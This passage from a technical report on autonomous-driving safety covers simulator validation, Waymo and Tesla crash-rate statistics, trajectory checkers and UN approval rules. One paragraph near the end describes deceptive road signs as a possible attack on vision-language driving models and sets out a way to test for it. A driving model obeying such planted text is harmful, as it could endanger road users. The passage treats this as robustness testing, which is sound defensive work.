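None of these comparisons meets every condition. The nuPlan comparisons are fair to the planners but don't test perception. CARLA's map track comes closest, although CaRINA is an academic system and a better modular design might have done better. Large studies that run many planners on one platform help by testing them on the same routes. For example, *Self-driving cars* (2025) runs the leading planners from the CARLA, Waymo and nuPlan leaderboards on CARLA's second leaderboard.

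The newest closed-loop work mostly compares unified models with one another. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests UniAD, AutoVLA, DrivoR and others in AlpaSim, HUGSIM and a newer test called Odyssey. The KE:SAI policy's lead over Alpamayo in AlpaSim is also a result between unified models. The organisers of an AlpaSim challenge could usefully enter Autoware, either with the same cameras as the other entrants or with lidar added for all, since Autoware's default detector depends on lidar.

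### How well simulator scores predict real driving

Researchers can check a simulator by repeating real drives in it. *Sim2Val* (2025) did this with road tests of an end-to-end driving model. It replayed the first two seconds of events such as intersections, bends and stops, then let the model drive the next eight seconds in simulation. The car's distances from the centre of its lane and from the nearest road user correlated strongly with those in the real drives.

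A correlation like this is useful even if the simulator is biased. Suppose a team has $n$ road tests, with an average result of $\bar F_n$. Simulated versions of the same tests average $\bar G_n$, and a much larger set of simulations averages $\bar G_k$. A better estimate of real performance is

$$\hat\mu = \bar F_n - \beta\,(\bar G_n - \bar G_k),$$

where $\beta$ reflects how strongly real results change with simulated ones. If 100 road tests show an average lane error of 0.30 metres, their simulated versions average 0.28, and 10,000 other simulations average 0.25, the road tests were probably harder than usual. With $\beta = 0.8$, the corrected estimate is $0.30 - 0.8 \times 0.03 = 0.276$ metres.

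With enough simulations, the variance of the estimate falls to about $1-\rho^2$ of its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation. In a separate nuPlan experiment, *Sim2Val* found a $\rho^2$ of 0.57 at intersections. If a simulator's results correlated that strongly with road results, 100 road tests combined with simulation would give an estimate as precise as about 230 road tests alone.

However, lane position is much easier to validate than crashes, because lane error can be measured on every drive, while a few hundred ten-second events will probably include no collisions. A simulator could reproduce lane-keeping almost perfectly and still be wrong about whether the model detects a pedestrian in dark clothes.

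Other studies have tried to isolate the effect of the rendered images. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) measures how far simulated drives drift from real ones when the same onboard software is in control. The drift was similar whether the software received what it had perceived on the real road or had to perceive rendered images, which suggests that rendering added little error on those drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares driving models in AlpaSim with two different image generators while keeping the traffic, physics and starting positions the same. This can reveal results that depend on one generator, but it could miss a flaw that both generators share.

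A simulator can also fail to predict the difference between two policies. In the Ford van trials in Madison, two policies that had performed almost equally in CARLA differed widely in performance on the road, although the road trials covered different problems.

Companies that operate cars could do much better. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) evaluated its policies both in simulation and in a real driver-assistance system, so the necessary data can be collected. A convincing study would drive at least five policies with clearly different simulator scores on the same roads, then compare their ranking on the road with their ranking in simulation. With five policies, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance only once in 120 times. The study should rank the policies separately for interventions, harsh braking and close encounters, because a simulator that predicts one may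 not predict the others.

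## Reading crash records from public roads

Crashes are so rare that a few hundred road tests can't show whether a simulator predicts them correctly. Driverless passenger fleets have covered far more distance. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, and Tesla's had driven about two million by the end of September.

### How to build a crash rate

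A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Judging it also requires the rate at which human drivers have the same kind of crash on the same kind of road, and an uncertainty range that accounts for chance.

The number of crashes on record depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated cars under its Standing General Order. At first, companies had to report almost any contact. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They found 977 separate incidents, including a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. They removed those that happened off public roads, had a person driving or weren't really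 crashes, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police, even counting the "maybes".

Whether Waymo's driverless cars appear safer than human drivers depends on which incidents are counted. Waymo's cars had 372 of the 736 incidents in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a naive comparison puts Waymo's rate 83% higher. But only 64 of Waymo's 372 incidents were serious enough for a police report. Counting just those gives Waymo a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate.

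In June 2025 NHTSA raised the amount of damage that triggers a report. The change removes many trivial incidents, but counts from before and after it aren't comparable.

Mileage data are harder to find than crash data because no national rule requires companies to publish their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless service in 2023, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate without its mileage.

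The human crash rate must also count the same thing as the robotaxi rate, which is crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's safety hub, the web page where the company publishes its crash data, lists about 5.9 million police-reported crashes nationally in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles driven. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead makes robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are compared with human drivers.

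Chance matters most when there are few crashes. If a fleet has $n$ crashes, the 95% range is roughly

$$n \pm 2\sqrt{n}.$$

For Waymo's 64 crashes, the uncertainty range is 48 to 80, or about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that estimate was based on two crashes in just over half a million miles. An exact calculation, which is necessary for such small counts, puts the true rate anywhere between 0.4 and 13 crashes per million miles.

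### Why disengagements and supervised miles are not enough

A disengagement happens when a test driver takes over from the system or the system hands back control. California has long collected counts of them. A nervous driver who takes over at the first doubt will produce many more disengagements than a relaxed driver using the same software. Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. The counts are useful for comparing two versions of a model when the same drivers follow the same rules on the same roads, but they can't be converted into a crash rate.

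A different problem with supervised miles is that the supervisor prevents crashes. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles a model makes an error that would cause a crash, and the supervisor catches 99 out of 100 of these errors. The car then crashes once every million miles, which is better than the human average, but without the supervisor it would crash 100 times as often.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that owners must watch at all times. Tesla says that cars using it have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. The main objection to this comparison is that the figure, even if correct, describes a person and a computer driving together.

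The critics' figures also have gaps. Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in NHTSA's reports for January to September 2026. Such crashes rose by 186% in a year in cities and by 160% on highways. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that subscriptions to the system rose by only 67%. The difference is concerning, but owners may also be using the system for more of their driving, so the crash rate may have risen much less than the number of crashes.

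### Waymo's record

The table shows the crash rates on Waymo's hub for five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. They include every crash in which something touched the Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The number of crashes is calculated from the published rates and percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
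| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | 13 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 182 |

The self-driving cars had three of the most serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. A count of three is too small to be precise, but even the upper end of its exact 95% confidence interval (0.6 to 8.8) is 85% below 58.

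Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. This comparison is the most relevant to the pedestrian behind the van. Waymo also had nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, and in many of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

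### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate to account for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, are never reported to the police.

IIHS's researchers made neither adjustment and used all the non-freeway driving in the urban area around each city. The table compares injury crashes per million miles under the two methods. The middle column removes Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes by multiplying its benchmark by 0.68.

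| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | Benchmark without unreported crashes | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Unreported crashes account for nearly all of the difference between the two human rates in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times IIHS's without those crashes. This is probably because Waymo's cars do much of their driving in the dense centre, where crashes are common, while IIHS's area includes quieter places. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a taxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But it makes the result depend heavily on the weighting. Waymo publishes the data for each small area of the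 map, so outsiders can check it.

The comparison least favorable to Waymo sets its own rates, which include every alleged injury, against IIHS's human rates, which include only injuries the police recorded. Even then, Waymo's rate is between 47% and 63% lower in each of the four cities. This is only a rough check because the years don't match exactly, but it suggests that Waymo has an advantage whichever benchmark is used, although the size of that advantage varies.

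The same adjustment for unreported crashes affects Waymo's September 2026 claim that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. Waymo based this on its cars having been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, with at least one person injured in each crash. If the benchmark included only crashes known to the police, the number would be about 510. "At least" is too strong, although some adjustment is reasonable.

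### Other studies and criticisms

Waymo's staff have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, first with 7.1 million miles of data and later with 56.7 million. IIHS's analysis is more independent. It covers about 50 million miles through the end of 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall. The analysis was too small to show much about people outside cars, since Waymo had one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist rate was 19% higher than the human rate, with a range from 62% lower to 269% higher.

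Insurance claims are another useful check because they don't depend on what drivers tell the police. A study of 25 million miles described on Waymo's hub, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison was with human drivers in newer cars, so Waymo's advantage probably doesn't come mainly from having modern vehicles.

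Several criticisms remain:

- Nearly half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes were empty, so there was nobody inside to injure. This lowers the injury rate, but it can't explain the reduction in airbag deployments or in injuries to pedestrians.
- Waymo's cars may drive on slower streets. About 48% of their reportable crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. Neither Waymo nor the government publishes mileage by speed limit, so nobody can adjust for this properly.
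- The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating that average is a real benefit to the public, but it doesn't show that the car drives as well as an attentive person.
- The hub leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If one stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the hub doesn't count the crash. The human data have the same gap.

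Analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The figures leave out the newest cities, such as Dallas and Houston, and cover almost no driving in snow. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse, because crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

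A system with a low average crash rate can also have individual failures that need explaining. The NTSB, for example, is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On 22 July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Customers had travelled 2.5 million paid miles in total, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, but the other miles were driven with a safety monitor in the car.

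Zero incidents does not mean a rate of zero. If the true rate is $\lambda$ per million miles, the chance of no incidents in $m$ million miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} = \frac{3.0}{0.38} = 7.9 \text{ per million miles}.$$

IIHS counts 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in Austin, where the service began. Tesla's record was therefore compatible with a crash rate more than twice as high as the human rate, or one much lower than it.

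How impressive the record is depends on what "notable" means. The table shows how likely an average human driver would be to cover the same distance without each kind of event. The last column shows how many event-free miles a fleet would need to show, at 95% confidence, that it does better than human drivers. The airbag and serious-injury rates are Waymo's benchmarks for Austin, and the death rate is a national figure.

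| Event | Human rate per million miles | Chance of none in 380,000 miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 3.48 | 27% | 860,000 |
| Airbag deployment | 2.32 | 41% | 1.3 million |
| Police-reported injury crash | 1.42 | 58% | 2.1 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.17 | 94% | 18 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 99.6% | 275 million |

Almost any ordinary driver would have matched Tesla's record if "notable" meant a crash with a serious injury, but about one in four would have if it meant any crash worth reporting to the police.

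### Tesla's federal crash reports

Tesla's robotaxis did have incidents during those miles. Motorhead's tally of NHTSA reports shows 24 driverless incidents: three a month from May to July 2026, nine in August and six in September. Six of these had happened by the end of June. Another 19 incidents happened with a safety monitor in the car.

Twenty-four incidents over about two million driverless miles is a rate of 12 per million miles, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 18. This can't be compared directly with 3.48, because some of the incidents are trivial. In one, a Model Y drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists it as a minor injury with hospitalisation because a passenger alleged that they had sought medical care. It may well be the only driverless incident in Motorhead's tally that put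 someone in hospital.

Nobody appears to have sorted Tesla's reports the way IIHS sorted Waymo's. If 22% of the 24 incidents were serious enough for a police report, the same share IIHS found, that would be about five incidents, or 2.5 per million. The range is about 0.8 to 5.8, which includes the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, since NHTSA's newer rules exclude many minor incidents. The reports therefore don't show whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

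The crash records suggest that Tesla's cars have had more incidents per mile than Waymo's. Waymo's rate in IIHS's sample was 7.4 per million miles, when companies had to report almost any contact. Tesla's rate was 12 per million miles, even though it was recorded under rules that leave out more incidents. A gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the cities, streets and years were different, so some of the gap may reflect where the cars were driving.

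Published figures suggest that incidents per mile fell by more than half for driverless robotaxis after June, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles. Driverless incidents rose from six by the end of June to 18 in the following three months, but 苏 reports that driverless mileage grew about eightfold in that quarter. Six incidents are too few to measure the earlier rate well.

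Crash reports don't always make clear whether the automated system or a person was driving. Tesla employs remote operators who can steer and brake its cars, and Motorhead identifies five crashes that happened while one was doing so. Three have happened since 22 January 2026, when Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis. In most of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it didn't report a remote operator. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, Tesla classified the incident in another report, from July 2026, as a remote-operator collision. Crashes under remote control belong in the service's record because passengers were exposed to the risk, but they aren't evidence of how well the model drives. An assessment of the model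 should also count how often it needed a remote operator's help.

In September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, to its Austin service. It had eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Its crash rate can't be calculated without separate mileage for the Cybercab.

NHTSA has looked into Tesla's robotaxis since they launched. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) describes an inquiry into apparent traffic violations in June 2025, when the service had about a dozen cars, each with a human observer. More recently, the agency sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, with answers due by 30 October 2026. An investigation can uncover a dangerous defect long before crash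 statistics could, but opening an investigation doesn't establish that a defect exists.

### Companies without a comparable record

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 53 incidents in IIHS's sample, ten of them serious enough for a police report. Zoox had not published the mileage needed to calculate an incident rate.

Wayve, Baidu and XPeng do most of their driving outside the United States, so NHTSA's crash records don't cover most of it. None of the three appears to have published a crash rate that outsiders could compare with a local human benchmark. Baidu runs a large driverless taxi service in China and must hold most of the necessary data. Wayve's and XPeng's models have mostly driven with a person ready to take over, so their mileage, like Tesla's supervised miles, would not show how safely the models drive on their own.

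A useful record from these companies would give the driverless miles in each city and list every crash with its severity, including crashes in which a remote operator was driving. The regulator or the company would also need to supply the human crash rate for the same streets. Waymo publishes roughly this information, and the other companies could do the same without revealing anything about their models. A total mileage or a statement that there have been no serious accidents is of little use.

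### Why deaths are slow evidence

Deaths are the outcome that people care about most, but they are too rare to be a practical test of a new system. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started from the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. The calculation is the one used above for Tesla:

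$$\frac{3.0}{1.09} \times 100 \text{ million} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A single death would greatly increase the miles needed to show that the death rate is below the human one. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. At around four million miles a week, Waymo's cars would need more than 40 years to drive that far.

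Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but passing RAND's test also requires no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries on its hub. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

IIHS's data show that a record with no fatal crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in its four cities were involved in fatal crashes at a rate of 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, which is higher than RAND's figure partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.1 over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have averaged about six, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one to show that its rate was lower.

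In the same data, human drivers were in nearly 70 times as many non-fatal injury crashes as fatal ones, so comparing injury crashes gives a result much sooner. But a system could prevent many minor crashes and still fail in some rare situation that kills people. The best available compromise is to track crashes at several levels of severity. Waymo's advantage over human drivers grows as crashes become more serious, which is less worrying than if it shrank.

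### Why the records don't settle which design is safer

A difference in crash rates between Waymo and Tesla would not show which design is safer. Tesla relies on one large network and Waymo warns against pure end-to-end driving, but the companies also differ in almost everything else that could affect a crash rate, and any of those differences could be the explanation. Waymo's cars have lidar, which Tesla's lack, along with radar, HD maps and a separate component that checks each trajectory. The two fleets also drive in different areas and at different speeds, and Tesla's robotaxi service has often been confined to the outskirts of cities. When a Waymo needs help, a person gives it information, while a Tesla operator may drive the car.

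Waymo isn't a clear example of a modular system either, because it says it has replaced many specialised modules with a few large foundation models. The hub's 271.3 million miles therefore combine driving by several generations of software, and the published totals don't show whether the newer models drive better or worse than the old modules did.

A single company could answer the question much more convincingly by randomly assigning two versions of its software to identical cars in the same city. If the first version had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's current rate, and the second had half as many, about 35 million miles with each would be just enough to tell them apart, using the same calculation as for a safety driver's interventions. Waymo drives that total in about four months. It may already make such comparisons internally, but its public data don't show which software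 version was driving in each crash.

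## Guarding the model on the road and approving it for use

A fleet's crash record builds up only after its cars are on the road, and it is weaker evidence about each new version of the software. Until the miles accumulate, safety depends on a component in the car that can reject a bad path and on an approval process that decides whether the car may drive.

### How a checker handles one trajectory

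A validation layer is a separate onboard component that checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Designs vary, but the work can be broken into five steps:

1. The driving model proposes a trajectory, with positions and speeds for the next few seconds.
2. The checker calculates whether the car can physically follow it. Taking a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 10 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of $10^2/20 = 5$ metres per second squared, which may be too much for a wet road.
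3. It compares the path with traffic law, such as stop lines, signals and lane directions.
4. It predicts where other road users could go and looks for collisions.
5. It accepts the trajectory, replaces it with a safer one (perhaps the same path at a lower speed) or, if nothing passes, stops the car.

Checking the path doesn't require understanding how the model produced it, so the checker can guard a network that nobody can interpret. But the checker needs its own information about the road, because a list of waypoints doesn't show whether a pedestrian is in the way.

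### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) supplies formulas for the collision check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. For a car following another vehicle, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

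Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$ while the rear car accelerates at up to $a$ until it responds, then brakes at no less than $b_r$.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) on a straight, dry road. Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, $a$ 2 metres per second squared, $b_r$ 5 and $b_f$ 8. Then

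$$d_{\min} = 7.5 + 0.25 + 25.6 - 14.1 = 19.3 \text{ metres}.$$

If the model's path would close the gap to 14 metres, the checker should reject it, because in the worst case the car would hit the vehicle ahead at about 26 km/h. The checker could substitute a path that keeps the gap above 19.3 metres. The table shows how much the result changes when each assumption is varied on its own.

| Assumption | Minimum distance (m) |
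|---|---|
| As above | 19.3 |
| Front vehicle can brake at 10 instead of 8 | 22.1 |
| Own car is sure of braking at only 4 instead of 5 | 25.7 |
| Response time is 1 second instead of 0.5 | 30.8 |
| Front vehicle can stop instantly | 33.4 |

The last row is the most cautious, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that treating every vehicle ahead as stationary would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values. The response-time row shows the benefit of a checker that can brake without waiting for a slow VLM.

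They give a simple proof that a car obeying the rule never hits the vehicle ahead. A collision can't happen before the gap becomes unsafe, and a car that responds correctly from that moment either regains a safe gap or stops in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of this proof for movement along the road, and a method for extending the guarantee to working code.

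The proof fails if the front vehicle brakes harder than assumed or starts to reverse. It also assumes that the measured distance and speeds are correct. An error of nearly eight metres, typical of the best VLM in the Qwen team's distance test, could make a 14-metre gap look like nearly 22 metres, and the checker would accept the dangerous path. RSS guarantees only that the car won't cause a crash, so a car boxed in by traffic can still be hit.

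### A checker or an arbiter

Waymo describes its validation layer as a separate, AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision. The company's driving model outputs objects and road layout alongside its learned vectors to make these checks possible.

NVIDIA uses two planners, a conventional driving system and a reasoning system, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a sponsored report on a conference in Japan. Each planner generates trajectories, and an arbitration layer evaluates them in real time and selects one. A PwC consultant at the event said that combining rules for safety limits with end-to-end AI for judging situations had become the mainstream approach.

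With NVIDIA's arrangement, a complete alternative path is usually ready when one planner makes a mistake, but the arbiter has to identify which planner is wrong. Suppose the reasoning system detects feet under the van and slows down, while the conventional system has no pedestrian on its list of objects and carries on. If the arbiter judges both paths by that list, slowing down looks like a needless loss of progress, and the arbiter may choose the worse path. A checker like Waymo's avoids that error because it doesn't compare paths for progress, but it can't add caution for a danger it hasn't detected.

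Waymo says that the part of its model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so the driver and the checker probably share some of their perception and aren't fully independent. Because Waymo's checker uses AI, it also needs its own safety evidence. Neither company appears to have published how often its guard intervenes, how often those interventions are correct, or how many dangerous paths it misses. Without those figures, outsiders can't say which arrangement works better.

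### What a guard misses

The most serious gap is that the planner and the checker can both miss the same object. If neither detects a pedestrian in dark clothes, a path straight through the pedestrian satisfies every rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require that any object be detectable by at least two independent sensing subsystems. They aim for no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving, and argue that their design could be validated with about 100,000 hours of recorded data.

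When two subsystems are meant to cover for each other, what matters most is how often they fail together, which separate tests of each don't measure. If each makes a dangerous miss in one hour out of 32,000, and the misses are independent, both will miss in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But darkness, glare and heavy rain can affect several sensors at once. If 1% of one subsystem's misses coincide with the other's, both will miss in the same hour once in 3.2 million hours, about 300 times as often.

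A guard may also detect the pedestrian too late. With the response and braking values used above, a car travelling at 40 km/h needs 20.5 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, the car will still be doing about 33 km/h when it reaches them. To stop in time, it must already have slowed to 28 km/h beside the van. RSS includes a rule about areas with limited visibility, but somebody has to decide which blind spots it should apply to. The Japanese company Turing is trying to teach its end-to-end model this caution by having it infer from camera images what might be in the blind spots, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special.

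Some bad plans break no rules. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. Driving past it could pass a check of physics, traffic law and collisions, and Waymo relies on its VLM to suggest turning around or taking another route.

### The cost of false alarms

A stricter checker catches more bad trajectories but also rejects more good ones. If it assesses ten trajectories a second and wrongly rejects one in a million, it will raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet covering Waymo's four million miles a week, or 200,000 hours at an average of 20 mph, would have about 7,200 false alarms a week. If only one proposed trajectory in ten million is truly dangerous, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by ten to one even if the checker caught every dangerous trajectory.

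A false alarm can make the car brake hard in front of another driver and cause a rear-end crash. Engineers are then under pressure to make the checker less sensitive. Uber built a one-second braking delay into its Tempe car to deal with this problem. A better response to weak evidence is to slow gently and brake hard only if the evidence grows stronger. Developers should report missed dangers and false alarms together, because it is easy to reduce one by increasing the other.

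### Missing cameras, bad weather and deceptive signs

Removing sensor data is a simple test of robustness, but the results are easy to misread. VAD's planned paths barely changed when researchers blanked its cameras, but only because VAD was mostly continuing the car's existing motion. The Alpamayo models' paths changed much more in a similar test, which at least shows that the models used the images. The models did not drive the car in either test.

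An assessor needs to know whether the system detects the loss of a camera and responds safely. A useful test would disable one camera at a time in closed-loop simulation, including the one facing a pedestrian, and record collisions, stops and reaction time. The planner's paths should change when an important view is lost. If they don't, the checker should still slow the car.

Models need similar testing across weather conditions. Turing has shown its camera-based model driving on snowy roads in Nagano, which is encouraging, but a video can't show how often the model fails. A better test would repeat the same scenes in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, and report missed pedestrians separately for each. It should also compare results in simulated and real rain, since a model may cope with one and not the other.

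Deceptive signs are a particular concern for VLMs because these models read text. A placard saying "road closed, use left lane" might be a genuine instruction, a prank or an attack. A tester can show the model three versions of the same scene, with the placard blank, with harmless text and with a false instruction, to separate the effect of the words from that of an unfamiliar object. If the model has no failures in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. A checker with a map may catch a path into the oncoming lane, but it is less likely to catch an unnecessary stop caused by a false sign.

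### What a release argument contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with the operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the car may drive. It then lists the hazards in that domain, with a claim about each one and the evidence for that claim.

In the example of the pedestrian and the van, the claim might be that the car can stop for anyone who steps out from behind a parked vehicle on streets with a 40 km/h limit, in daylight and dry weather. The evidence should include how often the system misses a half-hidden person at 12 metres, whether it slows to 28 km/h beside blind spots, how often it collides in simulation, and how well those simulations match track tests with a dummy. A high PDMS or a reasoning trace that mentions the pedestrian is not enough to support the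 claim.

Three standards help to organise the argument for a learned planner:

- ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a working camera that can't pick out a person against the sun. Most mistakes by a driving model are of this kind.
- ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, including whether the training and test data suit the task and what evidence supports the finished model.
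- UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving or require a particular design.

They are most useful for exposing missing evidence, such as when a training set has almost no pedestrians at night, but none of them makes a network safe by itself.

Waymo is one example of how a company decides whether a system is ready for use. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) divides the work into hardware, driving behaviour and vehicle operations, and supports it with simulation, closed-course tests and public-road tests. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) sets out the company's criteria for releasing a system. Waymo says it deploys an improved version only after confirming that there is no unreasonable risk. Outsiders can criticise the published criteria, but Waymo still judges whether its own cars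 meet them.

Engineers have to keep testing the safety argument after release. They can choose warning measures in advance, such as how often the checker rejects a trajectory. If it rejected 20 trajectories in 10,000 kilometres before an update and 50 in the same distance afterwards, the increase would be 3.6 times its standard error and would need investigating. A sharp fall would also need investigating, because it could mean that the checker had stopped detecting danger.

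Updates are especially hard to test in end-to-end models. In a modular system, a change to the pedestrian detector first affects a limited number of parts, though the whole system still needs testing. Retraining a single end-to-end network can change any part of its behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a simulator that predicts crashes well for one policy may not do so for the next, because the new policy may confuse other drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model. Developers therefore need to repeat the closed-loop and robustness tests on the exact version they will install, and recheck the simulator against a sample of real drives.

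### The UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation extends similar requirements to countries with other systems. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and can't be before late January 2027, because countries have six months from late July to object, according to the legal notice from the United Nations (2026). The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave a shorter timeline, with entry into force expected within about a month.

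Manufacturers will have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They will need a safety management system, a safety case, credible tests, monitoring after release and an onboard data recorder. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely on these measures more than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

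An end-to-end model can therefore qualify for approval without separate perception and planning modules. Its manufacturer must still explain why the evidence covers the hazards, which is harder if nobody can tell whether the model failed to detect a pedestrian or detected them and misjudged the gap. The model also can't keep learning on the road. A UN working document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs treats a retrained model as a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and assess again before a controlled update.

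The weakest part of the rules is the comparison with a human driver. GlobalAutoRegs reports proposed guidance that would let manufacturers choose and explain their own method, with no approach presumed better than another. The choice matters a great deal because in some models of a careful driver, the person does nothing until the danger is clear and then brakes fully, whereas a really careful person would already have slowed beside the van. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, has objected to the human-driver requirement and asked for requirements that can be assessed and verified. The request is reasonable, although carmakers have an interest in lighter rules.

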